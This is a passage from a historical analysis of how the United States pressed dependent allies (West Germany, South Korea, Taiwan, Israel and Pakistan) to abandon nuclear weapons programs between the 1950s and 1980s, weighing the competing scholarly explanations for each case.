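Miller finds this convincing. West Germany had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States had ever given an ally, with hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil and physical access to American nuclear weapons, yet it still looked into getting its own. Rival theories cannot explain this, because they predict that an ally whose patron shares its enemies will have no interest in nuclear weapons. Miller adds that dropping the MLF seems to have weakened the American promise to stay and led Bonn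 to consider nuclear weapons again. A share in controlling the weapons may therefore have been an important part of the reassurance.

In February 1968, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, made the threat that matters most to Gerzhoy's account of the treaty. He told Rainer Barzel, Kiesinger's envoy and the leader of the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, that if West Germany refused to sign and chose to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "face a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy argues that after this, West Germany could no longer withstand the pressure to sign.

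Lanoszka has three objections. First, West German leaders had already decided against building their own bomb, so Rostow was warning them against something they did not plan to do. Second, the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over harsh pressure, a point Lanoszka takes from Makreeta Lahti and Jonas Schneider. Schneider also debated the article with its author in *Correspondence* (2016). Third, Barzel's written summary for Kiesinger left the threat out. Barzel could have passed it on in person, but it would be strange to leave a threat to end the alliance out of the summary.

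Rostow's wording is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because in that passage he described only what would happen if West Germany both refused the treaty and built a bomb. Gerzhoy also says that heavy American pressure led Kiesinger to soften his language about the treaty, but Kiesinger did so during 1967, before Rostow spoke. Lanoszka suggests that Kiesinger's earlier hostility was a bargaining tactic.

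The best test is what German officials thought would happen if they refused the treaty. Kiesinger asked his diplomats this in late August 1968, after Soviet forces had invaded Czechoslovakia. Their September replies are in the Wilson Center's collection. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, foresaw "a severe stress test" that West Germany could survive as a member of the alliance. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the disarmament commissioner, expected "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats and little more. Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the risks, and a colleague in the Foreign Office disagreed with them. Still, seven months after Rostow's warning, two senior ambassadors did not treat American abandonment as a serious danger.

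Gerzhoy's case is stronger for 1963. Kennedy made an explicit threat over the treaty with France, and the Bundestag's preamble largely satisfied him. But he was trying to stop West Germany from moving closer to France, and his own intelligence agencies found no West German nuclear program. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, on whose work Gerzhoy builds, argues that American pressure also helped to remove Adenauer that year. Lanoszka replies that Adenauer's party had already agreed, after the 1961 election, that he would step down. Kennedy's remark to Thorneycroft shows what he was prepared to consider, but Thorneycroft was a British minister, so the remark can't have influenced West Germany unless someone passed it on.

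Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops behind it, and look for nuclear weapons when they expect those troops to leave. This fits 1956 well. Adenauer's interest in nuclear weapons grew within months of the report about army cuts, more than a year after West Germany had joined NATO. Yet Eisenhower refused to withdraw divisions from Europe. If a newspaper report was enough to make Adenauer seek a bomb, that supports Gerzhoy's argument that no deployment could have fully reassured him. Lanoszka's theory has more trouble explaining 1967, when American troops began to leave but Kiesinger became more accepting of the treaty. Lanoszka could answer that his theory concerns large withdrawals that the patron makes alone, and that West Germany had helped to negotiate this one.

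His account of how the dispute ended is better supported. The Nixon administration refrained from pressing West Germany in 1969, and according to one document from the time, this "absence of pressure" helped calm German feelings about the treaty. The government then changed, and the new one settled in two months an issue that the previous coalition had argued about for nearly three years.

Dependence still limited what any German government could do. In mid-1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote that West Germany could not risk defying its allies, least of all its protector, the United States. Kiesinger, who never approved the treaty, admitted the next year that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower". West Germany would probably have signed within a few years even if Kiesinger had won the election. That supports Gerzhoy's view that dependence gave the United States power over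 West Germany, but explicit threats did little to bring Bahr and Kiesinger to that conclusion.

### What West Germany kept

By this report's measure the outcome was "halted", although France had stopped the only weapons project and in 1969 West Germany mainly gave up an option to build weapons. It kept most of what it would have needed to revive that option. The treaty allowed civil enrichment and reprocessing, and West Germany had the capability for both. By 1976 it was running seven power reactors, with twelve under construction and eight on order. Lanoszka cites one scholar's 1970 estimate that within several years West German reactors would be able to produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. In the mid-1970s West Germany also agreed to sell sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil, over American objections.

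West Germany's seat in NATO's nuclear planning proved more valuable than the critics of 1966 had expected. From 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pressed the alliance to modernize its nuclear missiles in Europe, and he helped shape its 1979 decision to deploy new American ones while offering Moscow talks to limit them. According to AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), he insisted that other countries take some of the missiles too, partly because he did not want West Germany to look like a semi-nuclear power.

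## Stopping South Korea and Taiwan, 1970 to 1988

South Korea and Taiwan went further toward a nuclear bomb than West Germany had, and the United States pressed them harder. Both were poorer than West Germany and relied on the United States for reactors, loans and weapons as well as protection. Neither built a bomb, but each had to give up the attempt more than once, because after it first promised to stop, its scientists stayed in place and the fears that had prompted their work remained.

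### The division that left

In the late 1960s South Korea had about 50,000 soldiers fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, and its president, Park Chung-hee, assumed that this would prevent American troop cuts in South Korea. President Nixon told him in August 1969 that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the Pacific. Within months Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that he wanted to halve the American presence in Korea. In 1970 Nixon announced that one of the two American divisions would leave by the middle of 1971, taking about 20,000 of some 61,000 troops. Park called the news a "profound shock". In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse by saying publicly that the rest would go within five years.

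In the same month, according to Lanoszka, Park's government set up two agencies that would look into making nuclear weapons. The threat from North Korea doesn't explain the timing well. North Korean commandos had tried to kill Park in January 1968, but he did not start a weapons program then. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed the same in 1970 and 1971, while the number of American soldiers there fell by a third. Lanoszka's theory that allies judge a security guarantee by the troops that back it fits South Korea well, though it had trouble explaining West Germany's behavior in 1967.

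He admits that he has no direct evidence of Park's reasoning. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, put more weight on Nixon's 1971 opening to China, made without consulting Seoul. Park's records of the decision may not exist, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two shocks.

### Shopping for plutonium

A 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American reactor fuel without American consent. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, trace its efforts to get around this. In January 1972 South Korea approached American and Japanese companies about reprocessing technology, but Washington objected. That May, South Korea turned to France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. It also asked Canada for two kinds of heavy-water reactor, the CANDU power reactor and the NRX research reactor. Both run on natural uranium, so they need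 no enriched fuel from the United States. India used a reactor of the NRX type to make plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974. South Korea also negotiated with a Belgian company for a plant to make plutonium fuel.

The weapons project, called 890, was less impressive. In a 1978 report that Hayes and Moon analyze, the CIA dated Park's approval of warhead design to December 1974, although one physicist and an explosives technician had been working on it since 1972. About fifty people worked on the warhead and more than 250 on missiles. The CIA thought the warhead team made little progress because of "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". Park made the decision alone and never commissioned a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons.

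His staff noticed that the United States kept giving Israel military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and concluded that Washington would oppose a South Korean program at first and tolerate it later. In the first section's terms, they put r, the chance that the patron would carry out a threat, quite low.

### How Washington found out

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul had only a "visceral feeling" that South Korean defense planners wanted a nuclear option, according to records in Burr's *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (2017). Firmer evidence came that November. Kissinger's staff heard that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977, and a French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, confirmed to an American official that France was negotiating to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. Early in 1975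 a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, wrote that "something is clearly afoot", according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017).

An American study in January 1975 estimated that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years. Washington had therefore found the program while it was still mostly contracts. South Korea had few of the trained people or half-built plants that had made withholding technology from Britain, France and China less effective.

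Some officials doubted that pressure was wise. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned Kissinger that a reprocessing plant would alarm the whole region and that North Korea would ask its allies for one too. But Lodal and Elliott offered him the option of relying on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections instead of confronting Seoul. They pointed out that even if the United States stopped the plant, South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb.

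### Working on the sellers

The State Department first claimed a legal right to veto the reprocessing of any fuel used in American-supplied reactors, and South Korea accepted this in the summer of 1975. That left the French plant with much less fuel to process. American diplomats then approached the sellers.

Canada needed little persuading after India's test. It dropped the talks on the NRX and made the CANDU sale conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Seoul did in April 1975. Canada also delayed signing its nuclear agreement with South Korea while the French deal was still in place.

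Bertrand Goldschmidt, a senior French nuclear official, told the Americans in 1975 that there wasn't much money in reprocessing plants, and that France would not mind if South Korea canceled and paid the French company's costs. But President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing didn't want to cancel the sale himself, because France's atomic energy commission (CEA) and the Gaullists in his government supported it and would have attacked him for obeying Washington. He asked President Ford to get South Korea to withdraw. South Korea, meanwhile, was telling the Americans that it could not withdraw without losing its credibility with France.

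France gave way before South Korea did. Late in 1975, France and other exporters agreed to guidelines that called for restraint in selling reprocessing plants. In December the French company told a South Korean official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted the plant was for peaceful use. South Korea canceled the contract the following month.

Choi and Lee argue that Seoul gave up once it saw that France would not deliver, and the dates support them. They also argue that American help with French missiles, described earlier, won Giscard over. This is less certain, because Goldschmidt had already said that France would not fight for the sale, and Ford had not approved the Control Data computer that the French wanted. If there was a trade, France did its part before getting everything it had asked for.

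Persuading the seller has some advantages over pressing the ally directly. France could give up the plant more easily because to France it was a modest export order, while South Korea treated it as a matter of sovereignty and equal treatment. The common guidelines also made it less likely that another exporter would take the order. The method works only if there are few sellers and all of them cooperate. The Belgian company did not end its contract with South Korea until November 1977. When Washington opposed the sale of an American missile propellant plant, South Korea bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead.

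### Loans, and a threat to the alliance

While diplomats pressed France and Canada, the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, asked the South Korean government to cancel the plant. Ministers replied that it was for study only, and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France without American objections. Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw". In October 1975 the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter. American officials answered that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

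Sneider's most effective threat concerned South Korea's second nuclear power station, Kori-2. The country was industrializing fast, and the imported share of its energy had grown from under 10 percent to over 50 percent by the early 1970s. It wanted nuclear power and needed American credit to pay for it. According to a cable at the National Security Archive, the administration was prepared to withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in reactor credits if South Korea went ahead with the French plant.

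This threat was believable partly because the White House did not fully control it. Two members of Congress who dealt with the loan had already postponed hearings on it, and the responsible committees had warned that approval was unlikely unless the plant was canceled. A president might forgive an ally he needed, but Seoul could not count on Congress to do the same. The threat resembles the reactor fuel example in the first section.

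South Korea still refused twice that autumn. Kissinger, whose advisers detected "an element of bluff", approved stronger pressure on 2 December. After the cancellation in January 1976, he agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

Lanoszka found no document in which Washington unambiguously threatened to end the alliance as well, though many accounts say it did, and much of the evidence comes from interviews decades later. The best record from the time is a note by the British ambassador in Seoul. Sneider had told him of orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons from Korea. That threat was severe, but it did not include withdrawing the troops or ending the treaty. Donald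 Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, reportedly warned in May 1976 that Washington might review its whole relationship with South Korea. Seoul had already canceled the plant by then, so his warning can only have affected what remained of the program.

### Carter and the end of Project 890

Project 890 continued after the cancellation. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry files indicate Park dropped his nuclear plans in early 1976. The CIA thought he did not suspend the weapons project until that December. It attributed the decision to American pressure, but also to the project's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb.

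By December 1976 Americans had elected Jimmy Carter, who had promised to withdraw all American forces from South Korea. In January 1977 he asked for a plan to remove the American nuclear weapons there, and in May he ordered the ground troops out by 1982. South Korean ministers and newspapers began to talk openly about a nuclear option. A new government institute studied nuclear fuel technology, and in September the missile engineers went back to work.

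Carter wanted Park to know that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. But Carter was already taking away much of what that relationship consisted of, which reduced L in the earlier formula and made the threat much weaker.

Lanoszka suspects that South Korea may have resumed secret weapons work at this point. In June 1978, however, the CIA reported that it had found no evidence of warhead design, reprocessing, enrichment or stockpiling. It thought the public talk was meant to reassure South Koreans and to make Carter reconsider. But it found researchers who wanted to keep the option open, and some former warhead designers had moved to conventional explosives, where they could keep useful skills. South Korea seems to have been hedging rather than running a second program.

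Carter's own advisers, Congress and Japan disliked the withdrawal. Park raised it when he met Carter in June 1979, asking him to imagine dozens of Soviet divisions in Baltimore, according to History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. Carter dropped the plan that year after removing about 1,500 troops.

In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot Park dead. General Chun Doo-hwan, who then seized power, badly needed American recognition. In 1981 he shrank the nuclear research institute and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programs. Even so, South Korean scientists separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982, which the government disclosed to inspectors only in 2004.

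The limits on South Korea's civil nuclear work outlasted Park Chung-hee by decades. In 2015, a new agreement with the United States recognized South Korean research on pyroprocessing and let the country send used fuel abroad for reprocessing (Park Robyug, *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, 2025). Pyroprocessing is a way of treating used fuel at high temperature.

### The missile limits, 1979 to 2021

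The United States treated South Korean missiles differently, setting a limit on their range and moving it as circumstances changed. South Korea's engineers started from the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile that could also hit ground targets and could already reach Pyongyang from just south of the border. The engineers wanted a range of about 350 kilometers, enough to reach Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, and North Korea's industrial cities. But they depended on American missile technology, and to get it they had to accept a limit of 180 kilometers. In 1979, after South Korea had tested its own version, the two governments made that limit a standing rule.

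| Year | Maximum range | Maximum warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter range |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

The first limit, which lasted twenty-two years, let South Korean missiles reach the North's capital but not most of the country beyond it. Chun stopped missile development altogether in 1981, but revived it within the limit after North Korean agents killed several of his ministers in a 1983 bombing in Rangoon.

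North Korea's behavior probably did more to get the missile restrictions lifted than South Korea's own missile building. RANE Worldview's *South Korea's Hopes for Peaceful Nuclear Sovereignty* (2010), a consultancy's analysis, argues instead that South Korea forced Washington to lift them by building missiles against American wishes. The 2001 change followed a North Korean rocket launch over Japan in 1998, and brought South Korea into line with an international standard for missile exports. The 2012 change came after the North shelled a South Korean island, and the 2017 change after the North's sixth nuclear test. By then South Korea could build missiles without American parts, and Washington had its own reasons to want them aimed at the North. President Biden and President Moon Jae-in ended the limits in May 2021.

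A limit like this one suits a technology the patron can accept in moderation. South Korea got a useful weapon and American help, so it had less reason to cheat. The two governments could also renegotiate a range in kilometers, which is harder to do with a promise not to build a bomb.

### Taiwan's reactor

China's nuclear test in 1964 alarmed Taiwan's government, which had ruled all of China until the Communists drove it to the island in 1949. President Chiang Kai-shek wanted a bomb and overruled a vice minister of defense who thought it beyond Taiwan's means. The program began in 1967. Canada sold Taiwan a heavy-water research reactor and 25 tons of natural uranium fuel. The reactor started up in 1973 and could produce at least ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the reactor, also built a small reprocessing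 laboratory.

The United States pressed Taiwan's suppliers too. In 1973 a West German company agreed to supply a reprocessing plant, and the United States complained to the West German and Taiwanese governments. West Germany made the company cancel. This did not stop Taiwan's progress, because it already had the reactor and was learning to reprocess on its own. In late 1974 CIA analysts wrote that Taiwan ran its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

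Inspections were awkward because Taiwan had lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and with it normal membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors continued to visit under arrangements that involved the United States. In 1976 the Ford administration demanded an end to weapons-related work, and Taiwan promised not to reprocess spent fuel. Secretary of State Kissinger told the American ambassador to "refrain from expressing satisfaction" with such assurances.

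His caution was justified. After Carter took office, the Americans learned that the reactor had ports that safeguards did not cover, through which someone might have removed fuel unseen. The United States then demanded that Taiwan put all its nuclear facilities under their bilateral agreement, stop any fuel work that could lead to weapons material, and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan gave in because it was building American power reactors and needed American fuel to run them. But in 1978 the United States discovered a secret uranium enrichment program and had to shut that down too. Chiang Ching-kuo, the late president's son and by then president himself, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

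Scholars disagree about how much the threat of sanctions achieved. *Stopping the Bomb* (Miller 2018) uses Taiwan as one of four cases to show how American pressure can reverse a weapons program. According to Lanoszka's summary of Miller's argument, Taiwan continued its program in 1976 because it did not know how far Washington would go, and stopped once it understood the penalties in a new American law. That law took effect in August 1977 and cut off aid to countries that dealt in enrichment technology without full inspections. Lanoszka answers that Taiwan's enrichment program came to light within a year, and that a reprocessing program followed in the 1980s. He gives more credit to the intelligence that uncovered these programs.

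### Chang Hsien-yi

In December 1978 the United States announced that it would recognize the government in Beijing and end its defense treaty with Taiwan. It would keep selling Taiwan arms, but it was withdrawing its defense guarantee just after forcing Taiwan to give up the nuclear program that could have served as an alternative. Lanoszka suggests that Taiwan's leaders persisted in seeking nuclear weapons partly because they felt they had little left to lose.

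In the early 1980s the institute experimented again with separating plutonium and began to build a set of hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was an American-trained engineer who was also working for the CIA. In January 1988 he left secretly for the United States with his family and revealed the extent of the program.

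President Chiang died a few days later, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui succeeded him. American officials confronted the new government almost at once. The United States worked with the international inspectors to shut down the hot cells, and it made Taiwan close the research reactor by threatening to stop shipments of heavy water. The dispute had lasted through the 1970s, but it was now over within weeks. Chang later said that he had acted for Taiwan's good, because a bomb would have endangered the island, but some in Taiwan still call him a traitor.

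### What inspectors could not see

Inspectors check what a state declares, and in 1975 South Korea had almost nothing to declare. The French plant was still only planned, and it would have been under inspection from the day it opened. The international agency's board approved safeguards for it in September 1975, while the United States was trying to stop the plant. An American official told a South Korean visitor that the United States objected to having "a plutonium facility physically present" in the country, however good the inspections were. The CIA later warned that a state could legally stockpile plutonium under inspection and break the rules only at the last step.

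The United States learned from intelligence what each state intended to do with its plants. It learned of Park's orders, the military agency behind the civil one, and the purpose of Taiwan's hot cells before anyone used them. Much of the early evidence on South Korea came from talkative officials, Canadian diplomats and the French seller rather than spies. Taiwan's program was better hidden by the 1980s, so the United States needed someone inside it. Chang's evidence also made denial useless. Taiwan could answer American suspicions with another assurance in 1976, but in 1988 Chang was in the United States and could contradict it.

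### Which lever, and which dependence

| Ally and date | Lever | What the ally depended on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Denial through France and Canada | Foreign plants and reactors | Canceled the French plant |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Threat to reactor loans | American credit and fuel | Canceled the French plant |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Guarantee: a halt to further troop cuts | American troops | Suspended Project 890 |
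| South Korea, 1977 | Threat to end the security relationship | Troops that were already due to leave | Kept hedging, resumed missile work |
| Taiwan, 1973 | Denial through West Germany | A foreign reprocessing plant | Lost the plant, kept its reactor and laboratory |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Threat to nuclear cooperation | American reactors and fuel | Gave in, then resumed in secret |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Intelligence, then a threat to supplies | Heavy water, fuel and arms | Closed the reactor |

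South Korea's first concession came under strain because Carter reopened the question of American troops. Taiwan's failed partly for that reason and partly because the 1977 settlement left it with a working reactor and the institute that had run the program. South Korea's promise was easier to keep because it never had a reactor suited to a weapons program.

### Other explanations

Saigon had fallen to North Vietnam in April 1975, and Park believed that war with North Korea could break out at any time, so a fading threat can't explain why South Korea stopped. It might explain a little more about why Taiwan stopped in 1988, since relations with China had begun to thaw and Taiwan had just allowed its people to visit relatives there. But the institute kept building its hot cells during the thaw.

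Reassurance is a more plausible explanation. Ford told Park that American troops would stay, and Ford shelved further troop cuts. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were trimming a tree in the border zone, and the United States responded by sending bombers and warships. Hayes and Moon think this display helped persuade Park to suspend Project 890. But it came seven months after the French plant was cancelled, so it can't explain that decision, and Park suspended the project just after the election of Jimmy Carter, who had promised to withdraw American troops. Taiwan received no reassurance in 1988, yet it gave in faster than South Korea had. Reassurance seems to affect whether an ally restarts a program more than whether it stops one.

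Supplier cooperation mattered a great deal in South Korea but much less in Taiwan, which already had its reactor. Economic pressure worked in both countries, though it is hard to say whether losing the loan alone would have made South Korea yield, because France wavered at the same time.

The deaths of the two presidents mattered less than their timing suggests. The French contract ended nearly four years before Park died, and he had suspended the weapons project himself. His successor's weakness helps explain why South Korea also gave up what remained of the program. Taiwan's program had survived Chiang Kai-shek's death in 1975 without much trouble. Chang left before Chiang Ching-kuo died, so a confrontation was already coming. Lee Teng-hui was new to the presidency and had little control over the army, which probably made him quicker to agree.

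Interest in nuclear weapons resurfaced under Lee. In July 1995, after China test-fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, he suggested publicly that the island should reconsider its nuclear policy. He later said that Taiwan could develop nuclear weapons but would not.

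## Programs the United States came to tolerate: Israel and Pakistan, 1960 to 1998

Israel and Pakistan also depended on the United States, Israel for advanced aircraft and Pakistan for aid and arms. Washington tried to stop their nuclear programs with warnings, inspections and sanctions, but both countries still built nuclear weapons. American officials eventually stopped asking them to end the programs and asked only that they not test a weapon or admit to having one.

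### Kennedy's letters

Israel built its reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, under a secret 1957 agreement with France. In September 1960 the American ambassador flew past the building site in a helicopter. When someone on board asked what it was, an Israeli official said it was a textile plant, according to documents at the National Security Archive. American intelligence identified the reactor before the end of the year, and Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told the Israeli parliament that it was for research.

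American scientists toured Dimona in 1961 and again in September 1962, when the visit lasted 45 minutes. President Kennedy was not satisfied, and in April 1963 he asked for two visits a year, as the National Security Archive recounts. A research reactor needs to discharge its fuel only about every two years, but one making plutonium for weapons would do so about every six months, so inspectors who came once a year could miss a whole load.

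Ben-Gurion replied with long letters about the Arab threat and the danger of another Holocaust, and asked for a security guarantee. Kennedy refused because he thought a guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states. His aide Robert Komer expected Israel to go ahead with nuclear weapons unless it got one. Even a guarantee might not have been enough, since according to CIA analysts, Ben-Gurion had said that no guarantee or alliance could protect Israel without "adequate independent strength".

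In May Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. He repeated the warning in a June letter to Ben-Gurion, who resigned before the ambassador could deliver it. In July Kennedy sent a nearly identical letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, who had been in office for less than ten days. Some of Eshkol's advisers saw it as an ultimatum.

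The threat was less firm than it sounded. Kennedy's May letter spoke of damage to Israel's standing in American public opinion, and the ambassador told Eshkol that the warning was merely "factual", since critics of Israel might make trouble. Kennedy had also made the threat depend on the visits rather than the bomb, so Israel could satisfy him by letting Americans in. After seven weeks Eshkol accepted visits in principle but did not commit to two a year. George Ball, the under secretary of state, suggested replying as if Eshkol had agreed to everything, and Kennedy's answer ignored the differences. In a meeting that summer Kennedy had "wondered how one could prevent Israel from manufacturing nuclear weapons".

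### What the visitors saw

American teams visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. Including two earlier tours, there were eight visits, though the Jewish Virtual Library counts nine. None of the teams found the most important part of the site, a six-story underground plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

*How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each American visit. They hid the underground plant, disguised other equipment, and told the visitors that the site was there to train Israelis for nuclear power. Israel finished the plant by 1965, began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966, and assembled two or three devices just before the war of June 1967. The American teams that visited in those three years reported no sign of weapons work, though the 1966 team conceded a "bare possibility"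 that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the visit of January 1965. Israel was in fact reprocessing the reactor's fuel every six months, as often as Kennedy had wanted to inspect the reactor.

In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had built a reprocessing plant at Dimona or was about to finish one. The team that visited the next month said flatly that there was no such plant. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published an American intelligence report from December 1960 that had already correctly described Dimona as a weapons project with a reprocessing plant. Later estimates treated the question as open, and nobody has explained why.

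The visits to Dimona may have done some harm, because they gave officials a reason to believe Israel's assurances. The inspectors were not entirely to blame. After the last visit, in July 1969, American participants complained that their government was not prepared to support a real inspection. In Taiwan, the deputy director of the nuclear institute was a CIA source, but at Dimona the inspectors saw only what their hosts chose to show them.

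### The Phantoms and the 1969 understanding

Washington also hoped to gain influence through arms sales. In the 1960s it sold Israel anti-aircraft missiles, tanks and attack aircraft, and from 1965 Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Shimon Peres, then deputy defense minister, had improvised the phrase in April 1963, when Kennedy asked him at the White House about Israel's nuclear program.

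In 1968 Israel wanted the F-4 Phantom, an advanced American fighter-bomber. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, tried and failed to make the sale conditional on Israel joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel had pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, so Warnke then tried to agree with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, on what that word meant. Rabin thought it meant testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging one, while Warnke thought that possessing all the parts was enough. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing the issue, and the final letters let each government keep its own definition (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*).

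Warnke stayed on briefly under President Nixon and urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, agreed. Packard wrote in July 1969 that failing to apply pressure would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The State Department shared the Pentagon's aims but wanted to start with persuasion. Kissinger, then national security adviser, considered both views in a draft memorandum that month and suggested that Washington's real aim might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb "from becoming an established international fact". It is not known whether Nixon read the draft.

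The surviving documents show that Nixon refused to use the Phantom deliveries as leverage. Two senior officials questioned Rabin on 29 July, but they had nothing to threaten him with, and he gave no answers. Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September. Neither country's archives seem to hold a record of what the two leaders agreed. When a colleague asked for the minutes, Kissinger scrawled that he had never seen them.

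In October Rabin finally told Washington that Israel would not become a nuclear power, and that it would not deploy strategic missiles until 1972. The following February he told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation between Nixon and Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

Historians have inferred the bargain from these later documents. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) concludes that Meir probably promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal a weapon, and that Nixon's White House then dropped its pressure. The inference is a good one, because both governments acted as such a bargain would require. In 1975, for example, the State Department refused to tell Congress that Israel certainly had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did. Nobody knows whether Nixon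 asked for Meir's promise or she volunteered it, or why he overruled his senior officials. Washington never again pressed Israel hard over Dimona, though in the 1980s it did press Israel to cancel a fighter aircraft, the Lavi.

### Pakistan and the sanctions laws

Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971. Early in 1972 its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons, and in 1973 he began negotiating for a French reprocessing plant. In 1976 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, offered him combat aircraft if he gave up the plant. In the spring of 1977 the Carter administration drafted a similar package of fighters, reactor fuel and economic aid, though Carter was skeptical of several parts of it. The army overthrew Bhutto that July, before it was clear whether he would accept.

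By then Congress had begun to write its own penalties into law.

| Law | What it penalized | Use against Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | Importing enrichment technology without full inspections | Aid cut off in April 1979, then restored under waivers from 1981 |
| Glenn amendment, 1977 | Importing reprocessing technology | Development aid stopped in September 1977 and resumed in October 1978 |
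| Pressler amendment, 1985 | Possessing a nuclear device, unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had none | President certified until 1989, but not in 1990 |

The first two laws were easy to confuse. In June 1977, two senior State Department officials wrote to their superior about the French plant and discussed the wrong law, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

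As it had with South Korea, the United States pressed both France and the buyer, Pakistan. France proposed changing the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that was useless for weapons. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, refused. His refusal convinced the French that he wanted a bomb, and they canceled the sale in 1978.

The cancellation achieved little, because Pakistan had another route to the bomb. A Pakistani metallurgist, A. Q. Khan, had stolen Dutch designs for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and was buying the parts through a network of agents. American intelligence had been watching for plutonium, and in April 1978 the CIA wrote that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away" and that the odds of any explosive program would fall sharply if the French deal collapsed.

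Centrifuge parts were harder to block than a reprocessing plant, which had a single seller whom Washington could persuade, because the parts came from many companies and most had ordinary industrial uses. By the time Britain moved to block Pakistan's purchases of inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuges need, Pakistan had already bought some, and it soon learned to make its own. The United States and Britain kept lobbying other governments to stop such exports, but by January 1979 American intelligence thought that controls could only "marginally complicate" Pakistan's work.

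### Sanctions, then F-16s

That month the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Zia called the information ridiculous and offered to let American experts inspect any place in Pakistan, but his foreign ministry later withdrew the offer. In March Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, met Zia and his foreign minister, Agha Shahi. According to Hummel, neither man denied the weapons effort, and both refused to stop it. According to handwritten notes from the talks, Christopher asked Thomas Thornton, a White House official, whether he would seek nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and Thornton replied, "Yes, but I would be acting irrationally."

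The administration did not want to impose sanctions on Pakistan. It had just lost an ally in neighboring Iran to revolution, and a January memorandum at the National Security Archive warned that ending aid would complicate the American position around the Persian Gulf. But given the evidence of enrichment, the Symington amendment required a cut-off. Washington announced it on 6 April 1979 and decided to do no more than the law required, stopping new commitments but still paying out money it had already promised.

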